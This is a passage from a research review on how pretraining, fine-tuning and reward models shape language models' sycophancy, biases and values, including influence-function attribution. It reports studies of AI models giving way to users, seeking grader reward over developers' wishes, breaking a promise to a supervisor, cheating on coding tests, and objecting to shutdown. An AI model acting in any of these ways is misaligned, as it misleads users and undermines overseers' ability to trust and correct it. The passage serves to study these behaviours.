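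Some kinds of post-training don't replace the pattern. Five versions of OLMo 3 7B went from the base model to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO. For these, the base model's score, calculated over all kinds of pressure together, was between 0.33 and 0.94. Reinforcement learning applied after DPO also changed the pattern little in most lineages, although OLMo 2 32B acquired most of its pattern at that stage.

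The item-level pattern may matter more to an auditor than the average. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of stories on which Tülu 3 70B gave way most. A list based on the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90 per cent correct, and one based on a sibling, another assistant built on the same base, was 50 per cent correct. Chance would give 20 per cent. Questions that expose one assistant's weaknesses will therefore miss many of a sibling's.

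### Why base models can seem immune

Gupta and colleagues' results appear to contradict these findings, because four of their five base models almost never followed a misleading cue. In OLMo 2 7B, a cue changed 5.3 per cent of known answers in the base model and 57.7 per cent after SFT.

Gupta and colleagues record a flip only if the suggested answer becomes the model's most likely one, while Huang and Cai average changes in probability. For example, a cue might lower a base model's probability for the right answer from 0.60 to 0.45 and raise its probability for the suggested answer from 0.20 to 0.40. The suggested answer's probability would double, but Gupta and colleagues would record no flip because the right answer would still be more likely.

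They also test whether a model abandons an answer it would have chosen itself. Huang and Cai instead plant the answer, and half the time it is one the model may never have favoured, which is probably easier to give up. Huang and Cai cite another study in which most of the base models rarely abandoned their own correct answers under a bare challenge, but tuned models did.

Only one of the seven cues that Gupta and colleagues used is a suggestion from the user. The others include irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong answers. The user's suggestion was the only cue they found to leave a clear trace in the base models' activations. Some deference to users could therefore be missed in the total over all seven cues.

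The subject of the questions also explains part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues used questions with factual or logical answers, while Huang and Cai mainly used moral stories. When Huang and Cai switched to factual claims, the base Llama 3.1 8B had a capitulation score of only 0.06, which agrees with Gupta and colleagues, who found almost no flips in the same model. But the base OLMo 3 7B still scored 0.39 on factual claims, so the subject can't explain all of the difference.

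The two sets of results are compatible if base models already tend to agree with what a user says, and post-training often strengthens that tendency enough to override correct answers the model would otherwise give. Sycophancy would then originate in pretraining or midtraining and often grow stronger in post-training.

### Siding with the grader during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the model's behavior looks the same in both cases.

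Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what the model believes. They make two copies of a checkpoint and fine-tune each on thousands of invented articles, memos and reports. One copy learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that the company's leadership prefers the alternative. The other learns the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use that style:

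grader gap = rate when the grader favours the style − rate when leadership favours it.

The articles need to name two parties with opposite wishes. If the articles mentioned only the grader, a model that aimed to please its users might adopt the style because it assumed they would like it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the opposing party was the leadership, the users or an invented EU law. When the articles set two of those parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply learn the articles better, which should have widened all the gaps. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed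 on the other two.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

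The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on the grader than the earlier checkpoint's did. When it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it was the more honest of the two.

This measurement is less direct than Huang and Cai's, because each checkpoint goes through extra fine-tuning before the test. On the early checkpoint, both sets of articles reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all the articles made honesty more prominent. The results also come from o3 before safety training, so the released model may behave differently.

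In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing models for reward-seeking during training. A model that seeks reward can score well on a final safety test for the same reason it scored well in training.

### Why first appearance doesn't prove cause

OLMo 3's sycophancy jumped just as instruction data entered training, but the rest of the data changed at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that the instruction data caused the jump. Huang and Cai say explicitly that they can locate a change but can't identify what caused it. They also have only one training run per lineage, so they can't tell how much the timing would vary if the developers trained the same model again.

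A training stage can also reveal a disposition the model learned earlier. Suppose a model picks up from web forums that people often back down when challenged, but can't yet keep track of who said what in a conversation. Training on dialogues would teach it to keep track, and it would then start backing down. Someone comparing checkpoints would trace the behaviour to the dialogues, although the model would not have learned it without the forums.

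A behaviour that appears early in training may not be the source of the same behaviour later. The base OLMo 3 7B was already sycophantic, but SFT and DPO largely changed which questions it gave way on. Removing whatever caused the early sycophancy might therefore leave much of the final sycophancy in place.

To establish a cause, a researcher has to change something and train again. For example, one could run OLMo 3's midtraining twice from the last checkpoint before it, once with the instructions and once without. Bhatia and colleagues made a similar comparison by training the same base model separately on WildChat and on Alpaca. Højmark and colleagues compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap was 33 points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat. This difference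 is stronger evidence that such training causes reward-seeking than a rising trend in a single run would be.

Measuring the base model's contribution requires varying the base model as well as the fine-tuning data. Some experiments on cognitive biases do this by training several base models on the same datasets.

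## Training different base models on the same fine-tuning data

If two base models are fine-tuned on the same data and one ends up blunter, the data can't be the whole explanation. Cross-tuning extends this comparison by fine-tuning each of several base models on each of several datasets. It doesn't require pretraining a new model, so a university group can afford it.

### Separating base, dataset and chance

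The smallest version of this experiment has two base models, each fine-tuned separately on two datasets. Researchers should repeat each of the four combinations with several random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Runs that differ only in their seed show how far apart two models can end up by chance.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have described in people. Their base models were OLMo 7B and Google's older T5 11B. The datasets were Tulu-2, which contains conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which contains single questions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks. Each base model already had a published version tuned on one of the two datasets, so the experiment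 amounted to swapping the datasets. They trained 12 models, using three random seeds for each combination of base model and dataset.

They tested each model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, both versions ask what share of a budget to allocate, but one first asks whether the share should be more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means a bias in the direction usually found in people. The table gives the scores for the framing effect, in which answers change when the same facts are described differently.

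| | Tulu-2 (three seeds) | Flan (three seeds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 7B | 0.66, 0.32, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.36 |
| T5 11B | 0.14, 0.22, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.29 |

Variance decomposition treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + effect of the base + effect of the dataset + interaction + chance.

The overall average here is 0.31, and the squared distances of the 12 scores from it add up to 0.60. The OLMo models average 0.50 and the T5 models 0.12. If every model scored exactly the average for its base, the squared distances would add up to

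6 × (0.50 − 0.31)² + 6 × (0.12 − 0.31)² = 0.43,

so the base accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation. The same calculation for the datasets, which average 0.33 and 0.29, gives 1 per cent. Nearly all the rest is variation between seeds.

Itzhak and colleagues don't report this calculation, but they publish the score of every run, so readers can do it for the other biases.

| Bias | Base | Dataset | Interaction | Seed |
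| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framing effect | 71% | 1% | 0% | 28% |
| Loss aversion | 1% | 68% | 2% | 29% |
| In-group bias | 5% | 2% | 22% | 72% |
| Negativity bias | 2% | 34% | 2% | 62% |
| All 32 biases together | 20% | 13% | 11% | 56% |

The biases don't all have the same origin. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, was about 0.18 after training on Tulu-2 and slightly negative after training on Flan, regardless of the base model. Across all 32 biases, the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning dataset, but the random seed mattered more than both combined.

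Some of the 20 per cent for the base is also chance. The 56 per cent for the seeds comes from eight independent comparisons (two within each combination), or 7 per cent per comparison. The base, the dataset and the interaction are one comparison each, so we should expect about 7 per cent for each even if it had no effect. Subtracting this leaves 13 per cent for the base, 6 for the dataset and 4 for the interaction, so by this estimate the base is about twice as important as the dataset.

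### Clustering the models

Itzhak and colleagues used clustering instead. They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and tested whether the points group better by base or by dataset. One of their measures is the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Then

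silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b,

averaged over all models. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By base | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

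Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. A clustering algorithm that split the models into the two most natural groups, without information about their training, did no better than the grouping by base model. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning adjusts them only slightly.

They are right to rank the base model above the fine-tuning data, but its effect is weaker than their wording suggests. Grouping the models by base gave a silhouette score of 0.104, which is low, and two models with the same base were only about 11 per cent closer than two models with different bases. When they used the scores on individual scenarios instead of one score per bias, the grouping by dataset also became significant, with a silhouette score of 0.034 compared with 0.066 for the grouping by base.

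The researchers had trained their models with LoRA, which saves computing by leaving the original parameters alone and learning a small correction to them. This could limit how far fine-tuning moves a model, and so exaggerate the influence of the base. They repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned, built on Llama 2 or Mistral and trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by base again worked better than grouping them by fine-tuning data, scoring 0.096 against 0.014. They don't mark this result as significant, and it couldn't have been, because there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three. Even the best possible split would come up by chance one time in ten.

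### A bias that only appears after fine-tuning

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On logically valid arguments, all six fine-tuned OLMo models had negative scores, averaging −0.21, and all six fine-tuned T5 models had positive scores, averaging 0.09. The choice of fine-tuning dataset made almost no difference. Before fine-tuning, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5).

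Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias that a model acquires in pretraining and that almost any fine-tuning brings out. Another possible explanation is that the base models couldn't do the test. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 28.6 per cent and T5 23.0 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, and it also tends to produce a bias score near zero.

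A latent bias might still be visible in a base model's activations. To test this with their misleading cues, Gupta and colleagues took the prompts on which a tuned model had either followed the cue or resisted it, ran them through the base model, and checked whether a direction in the base model's activations separated the two groups. Because the tuned model may have followed the cue more often on harder questions, they repeated the test with the cue removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, including the cue raised the base model's score by only 0.01 to 0.09 in the four model families other than Qwen. In tuned models, the corresponding directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. The activations of these base models therefore contained at most weak signs of the tuned models' later tendency to follow the cue. Following a cue is a different behaviour from belief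 bias, but the result is a reason not to assume that every tendency of a tuned model was already present in its base model.

### Whether cognitive biases are evidence about values

Most cognitive biases aren't values, because they don't involve a stable position on what is good or right. The framing effect, for example, is scored as the difference between a model's answers to two framings of the same question, so any opinion that affects both answers equally cancels out. A model that always chose the cautious treatment and a model that always chose the risky one would both score zero.

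A few of the 32 biases are closer to values than the rest. In-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group, is probably the closest, and here the base model accounts for only 5 per cent of the variation. Tulu-2 produced less in-group bias than Flan in OLMo and more in T5, but scores varied so much between seeds that even this interaction could be due to chance. One T5 model trained on Flan scored 0.67, while the two trained with other seeds scored −0.04 and −0.08. For stereotyping and social desirability bias, nearly all the scores were too close to zero to count as a bias. The experiment is good evidence that a base model can shape how its tuned versions reason, but it provides little evidence about their values.

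A second crossed experiment comes closer. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker thinks deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues then fit a model from research on human politeness, in which the speaker is more likely to choose a remark the higher its total utility:

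utility = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression.

Information is how well the remark conveys the speaker's true opinion, kindness is how good it makes the listener feel, and impression is how clearly it conveys the balance the speaker wants to appear to strike between honesty and kindness. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are estimated from the model's choices.

One study trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, using both DPO and PPO. With every dataset and method, Qwen put more weight on information and less on impression than Llama did. As expected, UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness among other things, raised the weight on information in both models, and HH-RLHF, which puts more emphasis on harmlessness, led to a higher weight on kindness. But these shifts did not make the two models converge.

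One exception was the balance that the speaker wants to project, which the politeness model also estimates, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. After PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended up at about 0.7. After DPO, Qwen was close to 1 and Llama remained more balanced. PPO used the same reward model, built on Llama 3, for both base models, which may have made their results more similar.

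Murthy and colleagues started from assistants that Alibaba and Meta had already post-trained, not from true base models, and trained them for a single pass through the data. The effect they attribute to the base model therefore includes the effects of that post-training.

### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

A developer usually makes a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing or supplementing its output with a single score, and training it on pairs of answers that people have compared. The standard method assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

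P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score. If the starting model has leanings, the reward model could inherit them and pass them on to any assistant trained with it.

Christian and colleagues tested this on ten public reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used the method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, which scores every token in a model's vocabulary (about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3) as a complete answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.

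Two of the ten models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom". But the Llama model also ranked love very highly, scoring "LOVE" at 3.250 and "freedom" at 3.359. By the formula above, that difference implies that people would prefer "freedom" only 53 per cent of the time.

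To measure the difference over more words, Christian and colleagues used a psychologists' dictionary of words for two broad kinds of motive. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family". They used 27 phrasings to ask for the best thing and another 27 to ask for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher beats a random draw from the lower about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

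The difference is larger among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a model trains against the reward. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma reward model included five communion words and no agency words. Those of a Llama reward model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so communion words were still more common.

Results for a second dictionary, based on moral foundations theory, are harder to interpret. On the question about the best thing, Llama reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words higher on both questions may be scoring them as more suitable answers in general.

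Public reward models also differ in size, developer and training data. In *Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, the base model alone explained about a quarter of the differences between the ten models' rankings. When the regression also included developer, size and leaderboard position, position accounted for almost all of the explanatory power, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for the base model. The three highest-placed models were all built on Gemma, so the effects of base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate in this sample.

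The split in the language models' own word rankings, described earlier, is better evidence for an origin in pretraining because it was already present in the pretrained versions.

### Why a base model's leanings can survive

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference training to preserve differences between base models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model earns reward for its answers and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the model's answers. Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability the reference model gives to it. For a given prompt, training tries to maximize

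Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. The gain from adding a little probability must therefore be the same for every answer, which means that

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = a constant.

Solving for π(y) gives the result that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point for DPO:

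π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the reference probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward. For two answers a and b, Z cancels and leaves

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Training multiplies a model's odds by a factor that depends only on the reward and β, so training two models with the same reward and β doesn't change the ratio between their odds.

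Suppose model A prefers "Freedom" to "Love" by 4 to 1 and model B prefers "Love" to "Freedom" by 4 to 1. Model A's odds of choosing "Freedom" are then 4 / (1/4) = 16 times model B's. The table shows what happens when both train on the same reward, which favours "Freedom" moderately or strongly.

| | Odds of "Freedom" in A | Odds of "Freedom" in B | Ratio of odds | Gap in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
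| Before training | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 4 (20%) | 16 | 60 points |
| Reward multiplies the odds by 3 | 12 to 1 (92%) | 3 to 4 (43%) | 16 | 49 points |
| Reward multiplies the odds by 100 | 400 to 1 (99.8%) | 25 to 1 (96%) | 16 | 4 points |

The models still give different answers most of the time with the moderate reward. With the strong reward, almost nobody would notice a difference, although the ratio between the models' odds is still 16. Whether a researcher finds that a leaning survives fine-tuning can therefore depend on whether they measure odds or percentages.

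The formula describes the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. The reference is normally the model after SFT, so the penalty for moving away from it discourages changes to whatever leanings the model has at that point. SFT has no such penalty. Two models that imitated the same examples perfectly would give the same answers, at least on the prompts in the data.

If each developer builds a reward model from its own base, the base can influence the result twice, through the model being fine-tuned and through the reward model. Suppose A's reward model doubles the odds of "Freedom" and B's halves them. A's odds then rise from 4:1 to 8:1, B's fall from 1:4 to 1:8, and the ratio between their odds grows from 16 to 64.

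Rafailov and colleagues also rearrange the formula to get the reward from the two models:

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Christian and colleagues apply this to models with no shared training history. They treat Llama as if it were Gemma after preference training, and ask what reward would have produced the change. This implicit reward is the log ratio behind the word scores described earlier. To check that their weighted version of this reward can find a known difference, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer the questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". Those ten words then had the ten highest scores.

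They compared every tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every tuned Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger. The pairs reuse the same few models, so they aren't independent, but they make it unlikely that the split is a quirk of one small model.

### Reward models trained on identical data

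Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. The gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. The models moved towards each other, with Gemma's scores rising for agency words such as "choice" and Llama's rising for communion words such as "families".

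Next they varied the amount of data, using 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank as the amount grew and had nearly closed at about 100,000 comparisons.

Christian and colleagues emphasize that the inherited leanings are durable, and two of their results support this. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. The two public models from the same developer still differed markedly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, the training objective for those two included an extra term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

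By contrast, the Llama and Gemma result suggests that ordinary preference data may be enough to erase some inherited differences, even when nobody selected the data for that purpose. OLMo 3's preference stage uses about 260,000 pairs, well over twice the amount that nearly removed the gap between Llama and Gemma. These experiments also started from the tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the initial gap could come from Meta's and Google's post-training.

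### Limits of the design

The effect of the base model can reflect more than its pretraining data. OLMo 7B and T5 11B also differ in size and architecture, and Itzhak and colleagues kept each model's original training settings, so OLMo trained for about 5,500 steps and T5 for about 16,000. The companies that make Llama, Gemma and Qwen don't publish their corpora. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to pretrain one architecture on different corpora, as Tice and colleagues did.

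With only two base models, we can't tell whether a difference between Llama and Gemma is typical of base models or peculiar to this pair. Adding more base models helps, particularly if some share a corpus and others share an architecture.

The fine-tuning data may be too weak to move either model. Nobody designed Tulu-2 and Flan to disagree, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changed little. The percentages in a variance decomposition depend on how much the chosen base models differ from each other and how much the datasets do. If the two datasets expressed opposite opinions, the choice of dataset would explain a much larger share of the variance. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, moved the same model in opposite directions by training it on data that took opposite sides.

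Data chosen to change a preference can overcorrect it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared five reward models on school maths problems. An older model preferred long answers. The developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove this preference, but those models penalized correct answers for being long and sometimes chose a short wrong answer instead.

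The choice of behaviour matters as much as the choice of data. A model's average on a behaviour and its pattern of answers to individual questions can also have different origins, as Huang and Cai's results on sycophancy suggest. A crossed design can test this if researchers compare the models question by question, but it can't identify what in a base model causes a difference. That requires searching the pretraining data.

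## Tracing a value to documents in the pretraining data

*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.26 billion different documents in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, too many for anyone to read to find out why a model takes a particular side. A keyword search finds documents that express an opinion, but the model may have learned it from others. Training data attribution instead estimates which documents are responsible for a behaviour. It needs only a finished model and its corpus, so it takes far less compute than pretraining again.

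### The effect of one training example

The best-known method uses an influence function, a formula that Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017. It estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had carried slightly more weight in training.

Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(z, θ) its loss on example z, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training is meant to find the parameters θ* that minimize L, the average loss over all N examples. The gradient of L is the list of rates at which L changes as each parameter increases, and it is zero at θ*.

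Now give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ).

The minimum moves by some amount Δ. Close to θ*, the gradient of L grows in proportion to the distance, so at the new minimum it is HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is the curvature of L. If g is the gradient of the loss on z, the total gradient at the new minimum must again be zero:

HΔ + εg = 0, so Δ = −ε H⁻¹ g.

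The example z can move the parameters much further in directions where L is flat than in directions where L curves steeply, because moving them far in a steep direction would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

The last step is to choose an output of interest, such as the log probability of a particular answer. If its gradient is q, it changes by qᵀΔ. Dividing by ε gives

influence of z = −qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

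Removing the example completely means setting ε to −1/N. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss on each example is ½(θ − z)², and the four examples are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best θ is their mean, 3, and the curvature is 1. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will move θ by

−(−1/4) × (−3) = −0.75.

The mean of the other three examples is 2, so the true shift is −1. The estimate is off because it assumes a small change in weight, and removing one example in four is a large change. With a million examples, the error would be negligible. If the log probability of an answer rises by 2 for each unit of θ, the estimated shift of −0.75 predicts that removing the example will lower the log probability by 1.5.

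### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that makes 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert.

The crudest solution is to ignore the curvature and compare g with q directly. A document then counts as influential if training on it would push the parameters in the same direction as training on the answer. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature of each weight matrix separately, using two small tables, one for the matrix's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to about 34 million. A variant called EK-FAC adds a correction based on the size of the gradients. TrackStar, another popular method, compresses the gradients, then estimates the curvature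 from how the compressed gradients vary together.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum. Developers usually stop earlier, when the curvature may still be zero or negative in some directions, so researchers add a small constant to the curvature, a step known as damping. With heavy damping, the constant is much larger than the curvature, and the method just compares gradients.

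Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, compared several approximations of the influence function on a very small language model. Their reference was a slow iterative method that needs about 15 minutes to score 500 documents. EK-FAC took under four seconds, after an hour of preparation, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference. Comparing gradients without the curvature gave a correlation of 0.22. Since the reference is another way of evaluating the same formula, this test can't show whether the formula correctly predicts the effect of removing a document.

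Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as one pass of training through the whole corpus, so researchers score only a sample or a shortlist. Bao and colleagues shortlist documents that are similar in meaning to the query. This works for facts, but it could easily miss the source of a value, because a story that teaches a model to value survival may not mention an AI or a shutdown.

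### How much of a document's influence survives fine-tuning

The formula above covers a single stage of training, but the behaviour of interest is usually that of the finished assistant. Bao and colleagues extend the formula to two stages, which can be illustrated with a one-parameter model.

Let θ be the parameter after pretraining and φ its value after fine-tuning. Suppose the fine-tuning data favour a value a, with curvature h, and that something also pulls φ back towards θ with strength k. Fine-tuning then minimizes

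(h/2)(φ − a)² + (k/2)(φ − θ)².

Setting the slope to zero gives h(φ − a) + k(φ − θ) = 0, so

φ = (ha + kθ) / (h + k).

If a pretraining document shifts θ, φ shifts by k/(h + k) times as much. With h = 3 and k = 1, a quarter of the shift remains. If the fine-tuning data have no effect on this parameter, h is zero and the whole shift remains.

For a full model, the same reasoning gives

influence = −k qᵀ (H₂ + kI)⁻¹ H₁⁻¹ g,

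where H₁ and H₂ are the curvatures of pretraining and fine-tuning, and I is the identity matrix, which here adds k to the curvature in every direction. The gradient g comes from the pretrained model and q from the fine-tuned one.

Fine-tuning can therefore change which documents influence the output most. Suppose document A shifts one parameter by 0.4, document B shifts another by 0.8, and the output depends equally on both parameters. After pretraining, B has twice the influence of A. If k = 1 and h is 0 for A's parameter and 3 for B's, fine-tuning leaves A's shift at 0.4 and reduces B's to 0.2, so A then has twice the influence of B.

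Bao and colleagues drop the factor k from the formula because it multiplies every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Their scores can therefore show which pretraining documents matter more, but not how much of pretraining's influence survived.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't include a pull towards the pretrained weights. Bao and colleagues add one afterwards, arguing that fine-tuned models stay close to their base models. In the two pairs they checked, the weights had moved by no more than 8 per cent of their original size. Stopping fine-tuning early keeps a model close to its base much as a pull would. If h = 3 and each step of gradient descent has size 0.1, each step preserves 70 per cent of the remaining shift, so four steps leave 24 per cent, almost the same as a pull with k = 1 would leave. A realistic k would therefore depend on how long the fine-tuning ran, but Bao and colleagues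 set it by hand.

The two-stage formula was tested on BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by asking the model factual questions and looking for sentences that state the answers. With light damping, the formula was better at finding these sentences than the single-stage version or a search for matching words, but it still missed many of them.

One example is closer to a value. Dolly, a fine-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, complied with a request for a toxic comment about Asians. The highest-scoring pretraining document was a mocking joke definition of Asians, mostly about Chinese food. The document shares the subject of the model's answer but is much milder, and the shortlist favours documents on the same subject anyway, so the match is weak evidence about where the model learned to write racist abuse.

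### Why a model objected to being shut down

Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. They used the EK-FAC approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one of the answers they traced, an assistant objected when a user proposed to shut it down.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential text shared some wording with the answer but was otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential texts were mostly science fiction in which an AI has humanlike feelings or wants to survive. This result fits the idea that a model learns to portray many characters during pretraining and that the assistant behaves like one of them.

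However, Grosse and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the stories, and their formula covers only one stage of training. The texts could also have ranked highly just because they are about AI. To reduce this problem, researchers could subtract each document's influence on an answer that accepts shutdown from its influence on the objection. Much of what the two answers have in common would cancel out, so the scores would depend more on whether the model accepts shutdown or objects to it.

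### A map of the sources of social reasoning

Scores for individual documents are noisy, so Matlin and colleagues averaged them over groups. They used classifiers to assign each web document in OLMo 3's corpus one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, which produced 576 groups, such as forum questions about social life. They sampled up to 10,000 documents per group, 5.68 million in total, and used TrackStar to estimate how much each document contributed to the answers on four tests. SocialIQA has questions about people's motives and reactions, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and two parts of the MMLU exam test knowledge of social science and STEM, respectively. The study took about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end GPUs.

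The document gradients came from the OLMo 3 base model and the question gradients from the Instruct version. To combine them, Matlin and colleagues treated the curvature of fine-tuning as the identity matrix. In the one-parameter example, this assumes that the fraction k/(h + k) is the same everywhere, so fine-tuning can't change which documents matter most.

The table combines the main results, with figures from the study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026). The second column compares each test's scores across the 576 groups with the SocialIQA scores. The third gives the score of one group, customer-support pages about literature, in standard deviations from the average group.

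| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA | Customer-support pages about literature | Extra accuracy lost by unlearning high-scoring documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SocialIQA | 1 | 16.0 | 1.60 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.9 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.06 | −7.3 | 0.17 points |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.8 | 0.20 points |

The other three tests correlate with one another at 0.76 to 0.86, so social reasoning seems to draw on different documents. Part of this contrast comes from one group, the literature pages, which accounts for 44 per cent of the variation in SocialIQA's scores (16² out of 576). Leaving that group out would raise the correlations in the second column to about 0.35, so SocialIQA would still differ from the other tests, but by less.

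Customer-support pages are a surprising source of social reasoning. The pages in this group are short and contain a lot of dialogue and words such as "I" and "you". These features may explain the pages' influence better than the label "customer support" does.

The map also doesn't show how much each group contributed in training. The largest group in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but Matlin and colleagues sampled the groups equally and report the average influence per document. A rare kind of document can therefore score highly even if it contributed little in total.

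To check the scores, they trained the base model to unlearn high-scoring documents and measured how much accuracy it lost. The last column of the table shows how much more accuracy it lost than when it unlearned random documents on the same topics. The effect was clear for SocialIQA, weak for MMLU STEM, not significant for social sciences and slightly reversed for ARC-Challenge.

A less encouraging later check used questions about hints, faux pas and puzzling behaviour. It ranked 24 topics by how much damage unlearning their documents did, and this ranking was essentially uncorrelated with the ranking by attribution score. Unlearning documents about social life did the most damage, but the attribution scores had put social life only in the middle.

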